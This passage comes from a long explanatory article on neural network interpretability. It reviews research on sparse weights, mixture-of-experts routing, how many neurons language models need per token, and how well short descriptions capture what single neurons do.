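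Let $L_0$ be the model's normal loss and $L_\varnothing$ its loss with the weight removed everywhere. $L_f$ is the loss when the weight is present only where the function is true, and $L_{\neg f}$ the loss when it is present only where the function is false. The two checks are

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}, \qquad \text{inverse} = 1 - \frac{L_{\neg f} - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}$$

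Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it only where the function is true cuts the increase to 0.0001, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it only where the function is false cuts the increase to 0.0009, the inverse is 0.1. A function passes if recovery is at least 0.75 and the inverse is at most 0.25.

In the paper's examples, the inverse adds little information because the two numbers nearly always sum to about 1, as one would expect if a weight's effects at different tokens add up. A function that is always true would get a perfect 1 and 0, so the researchers separately require that a function be true on at most half of the tokens.

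The tested MLP weights came from four models. The single check in the table uses one text sample that was not used to write the function. The robust figure includes only weights that do reliably well on average over ten further samples.

| Model | Training text | Passed a single check | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, about 99% zeros | Python | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model, about 98% zeros | SimpleStories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
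| Drori's dense model | SimpleStories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | varied text | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The abstract gives a range of 12 to 31%, which matches neither column. Drori's two models provide the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training data. By the robust measure, the sparse model had about six times the share of interpretable weights, but about 90% of its nonzero weights were still not interpretable. The researchers also count zeros as interpretable, so most of a sparse model's parameters qualify, but we learn little from this about the nonzero weights, which the model uses to compute its output.

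The true shares could be higher, because a short function of nearby tokens can't easily express an idea like "this phrase refers to a person". Most of the functions check only one token. For one weight that helps close strings, no function of the current token worked, but a function that could look back up to eight tokens scored 0.83. The choice of language model changed some pass rates by up to 30 percentage points, although the ranking of the four models stayed the same.

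### A speech-verb neuron

Neuron 2461 in Drori's sparse model looks simple from its activations. Its weighted sum is highest on verbs such as "announced", "whispered" and "said", and lowest on "is" and "are". The neuron has 86 nonzero input weights, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined the 20 with the strongest effects.

| What the weights respond to | Number | Effect on the neuron |
|---|---|---|
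| Speech verbs, such as "said" and "shouted" | 6 | raise it |
| Mostly verbs of thinking, such as "believed" | 3 | lower it |
| "Would" and "could" | 1 | lowers it |
| Commas and full stops | 7 | contribute to its negative values |
| Narrow patterns, such as "as" or "called out" | 3 | varies |

The weights show how the neuron distinguishes "said" from "thought". Verbs of thinking share part of their representation with speech verbs, but separate connections inhibit the neuron when a verb of thinking appears. A list of the strongest activations couldn't reveal this inhibition, because the neuron doesn't activate on "thought".

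Not all of these labels are reliable. The function for "would" and "could" accounted for only 27% of its weight's effect. The researchers also describe the sum before the GELU activation function, which turns large negative numbers into almost zero, so later layers receive nearly the same output whether the sum is −4 or −7. "Speech verbs" may therefore still be a fair description of the neuron's output to the rest of the model, while the weights explain how it avoids false positives.

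### How a mixture-of-experts model routes tokens

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces one MLP with several, called experts. A small router gives each expert a score for the current token, and only the experts with the highest scores run. The layer's output is

$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\,E_i(x)$$

where $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$ and $g_i$ is its routing weight, which is zero for every expert that the router doesn't choose. Mixtral-8x7B uses a quarter of its experts on each token and Qwen3-30B-A3B about 6%. Developers adopted this design to save computation, since a model can have many parameters but use few at a time.

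*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) shows that a mixture-of-experts layer is equivalent to one very wide MLP in which the neurons of all unselected experts are zero. With 64 experts of 1,024 neurons each and eight experts running, the equivalent MLP has 65,536 neurons, of which at most 8,192 are active. This is a form of activation sparsity, but nearly all the weights are still nonzero.

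Routing could reduce the packing of many features into the same neurons, because two features interfere only if they share neurons. If legal text and recipes go to different experts, their separate features can't interfere within that layer, and each expert has fewer features to represent than the whole layer does. But ordinary training doesn't require the router to group related text, and each expert is still a dense MLP whose neurons could each have several meanings.

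In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found that superposition in toy models decreased gradually as a smaller share of the experts ran at once, without the abrupt switches that Elhage and colleagues had found in dense toy models. The result may not hold for language models, where a router must divide up far more varied data.

### Architectures designed for interpretability

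Some researchers have changed the model's design to make experts or their neurons easier to interpret. Yang and colleagues first trained small transformers on chess games, because board positions provide known concepts to look for. For each property of the board, they found the neuron that detected it best, then averaged the F1 scores. An MLP layer 16 times as wide as the residual stream scored 0.53. Autoencoder latents from a model whose MLP layer was four times as wide as the stream scored 0.45, although the two setups had similar total parameter counts. Sparser activations usually helped too, but the sparsest setting wasn't always the best.

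Their language model, MoE-X, therefore uses many experts with ReLU neurons and a router that prefers the experts likely to have the fewest active neurons. Running every expert to find out would defeat the purpose, so the router estimates the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the weighted sums in each expert. If the sums follow a bell curve, the share of active neurons is

$$\Phi(\mu/\sigma)$$

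where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An expert with $\mu/\sigma = -1$ would have about 16% of its neurons active, and one with $\mu/\sigma = 0$ would have 50%, so the router would choose the first. Yang and colleagues report better perplexity than GPT-2 and more interpretable units than sparse autoencoders provide.

*MONET* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) used far more experts, 262,144 in every layer. Storing them separately would take too much memory, so one version of Monet builds them by combining each of 512 first halves with each of 512 second halves. Each expert shares a half with 1,022 others, so the experts are not independent.

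The loss in performance was small. The better of two versions with 4.1 billion parameters averaged 51.1% on eight standard tests, compared with 52.0% for a dense model of similar size. Inserting sparse autoencoders into the MLP layers of Gemma 2 2B lowered its average from 57.1% to 47.3%.

Many experts seem to have narrow subjects, such as US states or chemical compounds. Park and colleagues present two experts that respond to "Bay", one for "Bay Area" and the other for "Bayesian". But seven of the ten examples for the "Bay Area" expert are of the word "Water", in names such as "South Florida Water Management District", so the expert may respond more to regional organisations than to bays.

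Removing groups of experts gives stronger evidence. When the researchers removed the experts assigned to Python from a model trained on code, its success rate fell by 30.6 percentage points on Python problems and by an average of 1.1 points on five other programming languages. In a separate test, removing the 4.1% of experts most associated with toxic text lowered the chance of a toxic continuation after a toxic prompt from 93% to 77%, with no change in the average score on standard tests. These experiments show that Monet separates some kinds of knowledge into different groups of experts, but not that each expert has one meaning.

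### Experts in standard pretrained models

Park and colleagues also looked for specialised experts in OLMoE, which has a standard design. They counted an expert as specialised if its routing probability for one of 14 academic subjects was at least twice that for any other subject. No expert met this threshold.

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, argue that standard experts specialise in narrow tasks rather than subjects. They first used sparse probes to look for 58 concepts in the neurons of 12 models. For each concept, they compared the best result from any expert with the best from any MLP layer of a dense model. Single neurons in experts often did nearly as well as groups of up to 64, while single neurons in dense models did much worse. OLMoE, which uses about one billion parameters per token, scored higher than the dense OLMo-7B, which uses seven times as many.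 Mixtral, which has the least sparse routing of the models tested, scored lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B.

The comparison favours experts in two ways. OLMoE has more than 1,000 experts, whereas a dense model has a few dozen MLP layers, so there are many more chances to find an expert that does well. The researchers also tested each expert only on tokens the router had sent to it. They started with equal numbers of positive and negative examples, but the router may change that balance. If 95% of the tokens reaching an expert contain the concept, a probe that always predicts the concept has an F1 of 0.97. The probes therefore can't show how much of the selectivity comes from the neurons and how much from the router.

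Herbst and colleagues then described whole experts. They measured an expert's activity by the length of the vector it adds to the residual stream, because an expert can run on a token yet contribute almost nothing. For each expert, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a description based on the 20 passages where the expert contributed most. It then judged whether new passages fitted the description, with an F1 score above 0.8 for most experts. One expert in OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. Another handles word endings in chemical names, and one in Qwen3 responds to the administrative geography of Iran.

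The researchers also tested whether descriptions like these predict an expert's effect on the output. They chose 30 experts in OLMoE at random, had Gemini 3 Flash write 20 prompts for each from its description, and checked the prompts by hand. For example, an expert described as completing set phrases should push the model towards "room" after "the elephant in the". In most cases the expert was among the eight largest contributors to the expected word. About prompts written for other experts, 80% of the time the router did not choose it. The test measures each expert's direct contribution but not the effect of removing it.

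The evidence that experts specialise in tasks rather than subjects is weaker. Herbst and colleagues grouped the model's vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and measured how far each expert's tokens differed from the average for its layer. In late layers, the differences were much larger with 5,000 clusters, which they take as a sign that experts specialise in narrow tasks. However, such measures tend to rise with the number of clusters, because merging clusters can hide differences but can't create them.

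*RouterInterp* (2026) proposes that each expert specialises in a collection of separate, fine-grained features rather than one coherent domain. This could explain why Park and colleagues found no subject specialists in OLMoE, and it is compatible with many of the descriptions that Herbst and colleagues obtained. If an expert closes LaTeX brackets and also does several unrelated jobs, its 20 strongest passages might all involve closing brackets. A description based on them would be accurate but incomplete, as can happen with a polysemantic neuron.

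## How few neurons an ordinary model needs

Most developers don't train their language models to be sparse, but some models still use only a small fraction of their neurons at a time. *BitSparse* (2026) reports that in Nemotron-H-8B, whose neurons square the output of a ReLU, 92.7% of neuron activations were exactly zero. The paper also follows a model of 162 million parameters through training. About half of its activations were zero at first, as expected if random weights make half of the weighted sums negative, and the share quickly rose to 82%.

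Neuron activations in SwiGLU models are almost never exactly zero, so researchers have to remove neurons and measure the effect to find out how many a model needs. One way is to find the smallest circuit that reproduces a single behaviour, such as choosing "are" over "is". Another is to measure what share of the neurons can be set to zero on each token of ordinary text before the loss rises by a set amount. A few hundred neurons can be enough for one behaviour, while a large model may need hundreds of thousands per token to predict ordinary text.

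### Testing a small circuit

Arora and colleagues looked for small circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 458,752 neurons. Their main test was subject–verb agreement. Each example pairs two sentence openings, one with a plural subject and one with a singular subject, such as "The parents" and "The parent". In harder examples, other words come between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". The score $m$ is the model's logit (its raw score for a possible next token) for the right form of the verb minus its logit for the wrong form.

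To test a circuit, the researchers set every neuron outside it to its average activation and compute

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{none})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{none})}$$

where $m(\text{none})$ is the score with all the neurons at their averages. Completeness uses the same formula, but with the circuit's neurons at their averages and the others intact. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. For example, suppose the full model favours the right verb by 4 and the fully averaged model by 0. If the circuit alone gives 3.6 and the rest of the model without it gives 0.4, the circuit scores 0.9 and 0.1.

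The averages preserve whatever the test sentences have in common, such as the fact that a verb comes next, and the attention layers keep running. The circuit therefore needs only the neurons that help distinguish singular from plural, a much smaller task than predicting the next word from scratch.

### Choosing the neurons

There are far too many possible circuits to try them all, so Arora and colleagues gave each neuron an attribution score, an estimate of how much it affects $m$, and took the neurons with the highest scores. They chose the neurons using 300 pairs of sentences for each type of example and tested them on 40 others.

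The usual way to compute these scores is Integrated Gradients. If a neuron's activation is $v$ on "The parents" and $v'$ on "The parent", its score is

$$(v - v') \times \text{the average gradient of } m \text{ between } v' \text{ and } v$$

The gradient is the rate at which $m$ changes as the activation changes. The researchers estimated the average gradient from ten points, each requiring a separate backward pass through the model. Such estimates can be noisy in deep models.

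RelP, which needs one backward pass, gave better results. For each sentence, it holds constant the divisor in each normalisation step, the attention pattern, and the sigmoid inside each SwiGLU gate. The model is then linear except for the multiplication inside each neuron.

That multiplication would make the scores too large. For example, a neuron with a gate sum of 3 and an input sum of 2 has an activation of 5.72. Multiplying each sum by its gradient gives 5.72 for both the gate and the input, for a total of 11.44, twice the activation. RelP therefore halves both, so that they add up to the activation. These approximations affect only the scores, because the researchers tested the resulting circuits on the original model.

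Circuit size also depends on which numbers count as neurons. Earlier comparisons with sparse autoencoders often used an MLP layer's output, which has no privileged basis. Using the neurons' own activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

With Integrated Gradients, circuits made of neurons still had to be somewhat larger than those made of autoencoder latents. With RelP, this difference disappeared, and about 200 neurons, at most 0.04% of those in the model, gave almost perfect faithfulness and completeness. This count treats one neuron at two different tokens as two neurons. The paper's abstract gives a rounder figure, on the order of 100.

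The comparison was fair to the autoencoders because circuits could include an autoencoder's reconstruction error as an extra unit. In two Gemma 2 models, circuits made of neurons were again far smaller than those made of MLP outputs, and nearly as small as those made of latents. But the test covered only one very common grammatical distinction, and latents may have more of an advantage on rarer concepts.

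A circuit with few neurons can still have many connections. When Arora and colleagues pruned connections among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, they had to keep about 100,000 connections to get above 80% faithfulness. By comparison, the string-closing circuit in OpenAI's weight-sparse model has nine connections.

### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues then studied two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, has to get from Dallas to Texas, then to Austin. An earlier study by Anthropic had traced these steps in a different model, using learned units instead of neurons.

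For the Dallas question, RelP picked out 257 neurons. The researchers selected 23 whose automatic descriptions seemed most meaningful and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". These match the groups in the earlier study. Some labels are imprecise. The "Dallas" group, for example, has two neurons, one described as responding mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas.

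The researchers tested the groups by multiplying their activations by a number between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, all except "state". For instance, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state, as expected if the group supplies the state but not the instruction to name a capital.

This is good evidence that the groups affect the answer in roughly the way their labels suggest. It doesn't show that the 23 neurons are the whole mechanism, because the researchers chose them by hand from 257 and showed the result for only one multiplier, which they also chose.

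One neuron from the "say a capital" group has a surprisingly large effect. According to its description, it responds to the word "is" in statements about state capitals. The researchers varied its activation from zero to twice its normal value on 50 questions. For most of the questions, this could change the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from Austin to Texas.

Huang and colleagues, by contrast, had found no task in which changing a single neuron's activation was enough to produce a particular different answer, such as 2001 instead of 2024. That is a harder test than interfering with one step of a calculation, which only requires changing a neuron that the step depends on.

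### Zeroing the weakest activations

A circuit for one behaviour can leave out almost everything else the model does. Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire tested how many neurons a model needs for text in general, using the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In each layer, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neuron activations in the experts chosen for a token and zeroed the other 92.2%, which raised the loss by 2.9%.

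They describe this effect as modest. If the original loss were 2.0, a 2.9% increase would bring it to 2.058 and raise perplexity by about 6%. The weak activations are therefore mostly dispensable, but removing them does make the model's predictions worse.

The experiment also left the shared expert in each layer untouched. This block of neurons runs on every token, whichever experts the router chooses. The 7.8% that the researchers kept is therefore a share of the neurons in the chosen experts, not of all the neurons that run.

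Counting the shared expert makes a large difference, according to inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a post by a pseudonymous team on the forum LessWrong. On the team's figures, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. This is what one would get if the shared expert had 512 neurons, since

$$\frac{320 + 512}{4096 + 512} \approx 0.18$$

When the team ranked all the neurons together, so that it could also drop weak activations in the shared expert, the model needed about 12% of the neurons, or roughly 550 per layer, to stay within the same 2.9% limit.

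### A falling share and a rising count

The team also tested whether the result holds in other models. It measured how many neurons per token each of 23 open models needed to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. The models ranged from 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense models, which run all their neurons on every token, and six were mixture-of-experts models.

In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The number still rose, because the larger model has so many more neurons to start with:

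| | Gemma 3 270M | Gemma 3 27B | Large ÷ small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the model | about 37,000 | about 1,333,000 | 36 |
| Share needed per token | 37.9% | 21.5% | 0.57 |
| Number needed per token | about 14,000 | about 286,000 | 20.5 |

The number would have stayed at 14,000 only if the share had fallen to about 1%. The pattern is weaker in the other families, partly because they cover a narrower range of sizes.

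| Family | Parameters | Rise in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Rise in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 100 times | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 23 times | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 7 times | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 4 times | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models are sparser in the share of their neurons that matter on a token, which is the relevant measure for saving computation. But the number of those neurons grows with model size, so anyone who wants to read them all has more to read.

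*Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) is an earlier study that provides an independent check. It measured how many activations it could zero while keeping at least 99% of a model's accuracy on nine standard tasks. For each token, it kept the fewest activations whose absolute values added up to at least a set fraction of the total. If the activations are 5, 3, −1 and 1 and the fraction is 80%, the rule keeps the 5 and the 3.

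The study reports shares, but it also lists each model's layers and widths, from which one can calculate the numbers.

| Model | Neurons in the model | Share kept | Number kept per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 180,000 | 49.8% | 89,000 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 348,000 | 41.4% | 144,000 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 737,000 | 30.5% | 225,000 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1,333,000 | 25.9% | 345,000 |

The shares aren't directly comparable with inneratom-ai's, because the two studies used different limits and different rules for choosing neurons. But in both studies, the share falls and the number rises as models grow, which makes the pseudonymous team's main result more credible. In the Qwen2.5 family, the largest model kept about ten times as many neurons as the smallest, although the 3-billion-parameter model kept fewer than the 1.5-billion one.

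The figures also depend on the model's training and its task. The version of Gemma 3 27B trained to follow instructions needed only 16% of its neurons, and the share a model could do without varied by task. This variation gives more reason to ask, as testingthewaters (2026) does in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a forum reply to Goodfire, which texts the results rest on and whether they would hold for gibberish, jailbreaks or patterns that a model has to learn within the prompt. Such cases matter a great deal for anticipating unexpected behaviour.

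### Keeping only a few dozen

Even 14,000 neurons per token are too many for a person to read. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) tried much stricter limits. They treated the two poles of each neuron as separate units and suggested keeping roughly 50 of these units per layer. In Gemma 3 4B, that is about 0.5% of a layer's 10,240 neurons.

Without correction, the surviving neurons were a poor replacement for this model's MLP layers. The model's predictions changed a lot, and the error in the layers' outputs was larger than the variation in those outputs. The researchers then trained a linear map to correct the surviving neurons' summed output. With this correction, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original predictions than they did with transcoders, which imitate MLP layers using sparse units. The transcoders still reproduced the layers'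 outputs more accurately.

The map adds about 6.6 million weights per layer, which is substantial. But it is the same on every token, so any information that varies from token to token must still come from the few neurons that remain. A small number of strong activations seems to carry much of what the model uses, but one can't simply delete the rest.

The same study suggests why neurons do so well against learned units. In the later layers of most of the 13 transcoders it examined, about half or more of the active latents closely matched single neurons in both what they read and wrote. In these cases, the transcoder had largely relearned the model's own neurons.

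### What the router contributes

Goodfire measured sparsity in expert neurons, which may look more specialised than they are. inneratom-ai found that expert neurons' strongest activations fell on unusually few distinct tokens, but only when the team looked at the tokens the router had sent to each expert.

This could happen even if the neurons were not selective. If a router sends an expert only commas, full stops and semicolons, every neuron in that expert will have its strongest activations on punctuation, even one with random weights.

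To see how much the router's sorting matters, the team grouped the same tokens in two mixture-of-experts models using k-means, an algorithm that puts similar vectors together. The neurons looked almost as selective with the k-means groups as with the router's. Much of their apparent selectivity therefore came just from looking at a narrower set of tokens. The probing results of Herbst and colleagues have the same problem.

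The team has not run this check on the model Goodfire used. In that model, the choice of expert depends much less on which token is present, so the result may be different. The check doesn't affect the 2.9% figure, which measures how much the loss rises, not how selective the neurons look.

### Few neurons, several meanings

These measurements count how many neurons a model needs at once, so they do not show that a neuron has one meaning. Polysemanticity concerns what one neuron does across many texts. A neuron that helps with recipes on one page and contracts on another can be one of very few important neurons on both pages.

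The shares are also large compared with how often most concepts appear. If Gemma 3 27B needs 21.5% of its neurons on each token, it needs the average neuron on 21.5% of tokens, and hardly any narrow concept is that common. Some neurons may serve a general purpose on nearly every token, which would raise the average, but many of the others probably contribute to more than one thing.

Small circuits have the same limitation, because an attribution score shows that a neuron matters for one task but not what else it does. In a 500-neuron circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", Arora and colleagues found a neuron whose negative pole responds to plural subjects in English, such as "they". Its positive pole responds, less cleanly, to what seem to be plural forms of the verb "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. Both involve the plural, so this is arguably a single concept,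 but the task alone wouldn't reveal the second use.

Shabalin and Piotrowski found that when Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 were active. All three also responded to unrelated things, so the model had no single neuron for "red" at that point. Transcoder latents that combined two to four neurons were more specific than the individual neurons.

The researchers also looked for units that detect particular two-word phrases, using 1,500 phrases from web text. For each phrase, they took the best transcoder latent and the best neuron and checked whether the passage that activated each most strongly contained the phrase. It did for 75.6% of the latents but almost none of the neurons. The neurons did respond to the phrases, since they separated text with the phrase from other text almost perfectly in the probing test, but something else activated them more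 strongly.

How polysemantic a neuron looks depends heavily on which activations one counts. In an automated test by Shabalin and Piotrowski, the strongest activations of neurons were about as consistent in meaning as those of transcoder latents, but neurons did noticeably worse when the examples came from the whole range of activations. Cammarata likewise notes that his estimate of how many neuron poles have one main function depends on how weak the included activations are. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

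Goodfire's experiment gives some reason to focus on strong activations, since the model didn't need most of the weak ones. But this reason is weaker for some models than for others. In Gemma 3 27B, a description based on the strongest 1% of a neuron's activations would cover, on average, less than 5% of the tokens on which the model needs that neuron.

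## What neurons in ordinary models respond to and write

A neuron can matter on a token without anyone knowing what it responds to or contributes. Cammarata's October 2026 essay is mostly about what makes neurons fire. In Goodfire's technical follow-up, Tigges and colleagues sort a neuron's firings by the circuits they belong to. Shone and Dunlap, of Anthropic, interpret a neuron by the vector it adds to the residual stream.

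### Two classic examples reinterpreted

Cammarata helped develop methods at OpenAI for studying single neurons and was long pessimistic about understanding networks in detail. The essay, which Cammarata calls a working hypothesis, begins with the image classifier InceptionV1. Each "neuron" in InceptionV1 is a filter that the network applies at every position in an image, not an MLP neuron.

The best-known polysemantic neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape. Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese news report on his essay, adds that fox faces, flames and the V-shaped spray of a fireboat also excite the neuron, while round faces, balls and wheels inhibit it. Because InceptionV1 uses ReLU, the round shapes keep the neuron at zero and don't make it send a second signal to later layers.

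The original reading relied on feature visualisation, which adjusts an artificial image until it excites a neuron as much as possible. Because InceptionV1's training images include many cats and dogs, the artificial image can pick up whiskers or fur that have little to do with what the neuron detects. Cammarata's team used artificial images that activate the network more like real images do, and studied what suppresses the neuron as well as what excites it.

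The other example is the circuit that introduced superposition to the field. In *Zoom In* (2020), Cammarata, Chris Olah and colleagues showed a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They thought the network was storing "car" there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. According to Leiphone, the "dog" neurons detect symmetrical things that face the camera, and they feed into both car and dog circuits.

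This second reinterpretation has better evidence, because the team traced gradients through the circuit and cut connections to see what changed. The reported evidence for the V-shape neuron is mainly pictures. Fireboats and flames support the new label, since they share little with cats or cars except their outline, but it would also help to know how many V-shaped things fail to activate the neuron.

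Losing two famous examples weakens the historical case for superposition but doesn't settle whether it occurs elsewhere. Cammarata knows of no other published circuit like the car-and-dog one. But a 2023 study found neurons in the Pythia language models that fire on "social security" and many unrelated phrases, and V shapes don't explain them.

### When a network runs short of neurons

If a shortage of neurons causes individual neurons to respond to unrelated features, this mixing should be severe in a network with far too few neurons. Cammarata tested this by shrinking one early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network from scratch. InceptionV1 has no residual stream, so information can't bypass the layer.

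Leiphone reports that all ten neurons were interpretable but covered more. One neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles, and two others handled circles. Cammarata also trained improved versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found the same pattern, with one neuron for many kinds of car in a small network and separate neurons for different cars in a large one.

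This is a weaker test of superposition than it seems. In Elhage and colleagues' toy models, packing occurred only when features were rare. Almost every photograph contains curves, so the theory wouldn't predict much packing in a layer that mostly detects them. The experiments across many sizes are more informative because they include the later layers, where features are rarer. But an image classifier with a fixed set of categories still has far fewer rare features to store than a language model.

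### How a neuron acquires related uses

Cammarata attributes most remaining polysemanticity to what the essay calls recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron that is good at one thing starts to respond to neighbouring things, then to neighbours of those. This is how the "iy" neuron came to respond to "do it yourself". Leiphone describes an image neuron that starts with fields of yellow rapeseed flowers and spreads in one direction to other yellow things, in another to round things, and in a third to dogs in flower fields and eventually broccoli.

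The neuron is polysemantic by the usual definition, and someone who saw only its responses to rapeseed and broccoli would call it that. Cammarata's point is about why the two share a neuron. Under superposition, a network could have combined its features in many almost equally good ways, so you can infer almost nothing about a neuron's other uses from one of them. If neurons instead take on uses related to their main one, the main use is a good place to start looking for the others.

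People can find a link between almost any two things, given enough steps. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn about plausible explanations of this kind. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to predict the people's emotions, because it tested many regions without correcting for chance. Méloux and colleagues point out that several interpretability methods likewise produce convincing explanations of networks with random weights, and argue that researchers should test each explanation against specific alternatives.

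What looks like recursive generalisation may instead be a set of unrelated uses that the observer has linked. To test this, raters could try to connect pairs of uses from the same neuron and pairs drawn at random from different neurons, without knowing which were which. If they linked both about equally often, the links would be little evidence that a neuron's uses are related. Watching a neuron during training gives stronger evidence than looking at its final uses, because it shows whether the intermediate steps appear in the right order. Cammarata says that the pattern has held in every case examined this way.

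### The audit of Qwen3-32B

Cammarata's most quoted figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. They count neuron poles:

| Poles | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% |
| Two related jobs | about 7% |
| Not yet understood | about 2–4% |

The essay reports similar results in mixture-of-experts models and in models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. By comparison, the OpenAI project that Cammarata started in 2023 found only about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two figures are based on different models and standards, so they can't be used to measure how much more readable neurons have become.

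Cammarata says that the share of neurons with "one main job" varies with their depth in the network, how far into their weak activations one looks, and what one counts as a single thing. For example, one neuron activates most strongly for Donald Trump and more weakly for MAGA hats and people connected to Trump. That could be one job with offshoots or three related jobs. Closely related idioms in two languages could likewise count as one job or two.

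Cammarata looked more closely at some small sets of neurons, using strong activations, and found that about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures. This is a weaker requirement than having one job, because a neuron with four related uses would meet it. Cammarata advises against treating the number as precise, and included it because early readers of the essay felt lost without one.

The categories allow for much that other researchers would call polysemanticity. For example, a neuron that responds to the *Titanic*, steam engines and places where "boat" comes next falls in the first row, but someone who used it to detect mentions of the *Titanic* would get false alarms. Also, even if only 2–4% of poles are unexplained, a model with a million neurons, and so two million poles, would have 40,000 to 80,000 unexplained poles.

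Nobody outside Goodfire has yet checked the 90% figure. The inneratom-ai team, which measured how many neurons models need per token, plans to test it with a labelling study.

### Grouping firings by circuit

Tigges and colleagues asked whether a neuron has the same function when it fires on two different topics, so that they would not have to decide whether the topics count as one concept. For a given firing, they traced which earlier neurons drove the activation and which later neurons used the output, which gave a small circuit around the neuron. They then worked out what each circuit does and clustered similar ones into modes.

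They found that most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have either a single mode or one mode that accounts for the vast majority of the neuron's effect. The others have a few modes, which the researchers could still identify. One neuron, for example, has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes.

A neuron writes the same vector in every mode, and only the vector's sign and strength can vary. Later layers therefore can't distinguish "Colorado" from "tornado" using this neuron's output alone. They would have to combine it with the output of other neurons, perhaps some that respond to place names in one case and some that respond to weather in the other. A mode depends on the neuron's surroundings as well as on the neuron itself.

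Sorting by circuit also involves judgement. The neuron that writes "John" for both the password cracker and the Gospel author has different causes in the two cases but may have the same effect. A clustering would find two modes if it gave more weight to earlier neurons, and one if it gave more weight to later neurons. The researchers' conclusion is more modest than the title of Cammarata's essay suggests. They claim only that each neuron's important firings serve a small set of functions that a short description can capture, not that every neuron means one thing.

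### Three tests of the descriptions

AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Tigges and colleagues then had a judge model use each description in three ways.

In the detection test, the judge decided whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This is good evidence that a short description can cover what neurons fire on. But random text rarely contains anything close to what the neuron fires on, so a description that is slightly too broad or too narrow can score nearly as well as an exact one.

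Suppose the Colorado neuron fires in half of the test passages and the other half are chosen at random. The description "US states" would be too broad, but if 2% of the random passages mention another state, this error lowers overall accuracy by only one percentage point. If 2% of the passages where the neuron fires are about tornadoes, missing them lowers accuracy by another point, so a description with both errors could still score 98%. Passages about Wyoming and Utah would be a much harder test. Huang and colleagues used a stricter firing test and found many errors in older descriptions that had scored well.

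A judge with 95% accuracy could also be wrong about most of the passages it flags in ordinary use, if the neuron rarely fires. If a neuron fires in one passage in 1,000, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time both when the neuron fires and when it doesn't, then among 100,000 passages the judge correctly flags 95 and wrongly flags 4,995, so fewer than 2% of its flags are correct.

The simulation test checks how well the description captures what the neuron's activations do for the model. The researchers ablate the neuron, which worsens the model's predictions, then supply the activations that the judge predicts for each token from the description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the recoverable damage, which can be less than 73% of the total damage. For example, if ablation raises the loss by 0.010 and at most 0.008 of that is recoverable, a 73% score means recovering about 0.0058,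 or 58% of the full increase.

A description that only predicted firings with no effect on the model's output would score close to zero, so this result links the descriptions to firings that do affect it. The result doesn't cover weak activations and, like the ablation score that Bills and colleagues used, doesn't establish what the neuron is for.

The judge also wrote new text intended to activate the neuron, and this text produced higher activations than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. A description based only on accidental features of the top passages would be unlikely to lead to such text. But the result shows only that the description includes something that activates the neuron, and it may miss other things that do. For example, text full of references to Colorado might produce higher activations than anything in the corpus without revealing whether the neuron also responds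 to tornadoes.

Detection checks whether the neuron stays quiet on ordinary text, and simulation checks how strongly it fires when it is active. None of the tests is designed to find a rare second use that the description omits. The search for modes is the part of the study that could find one.

### Reading the output vector

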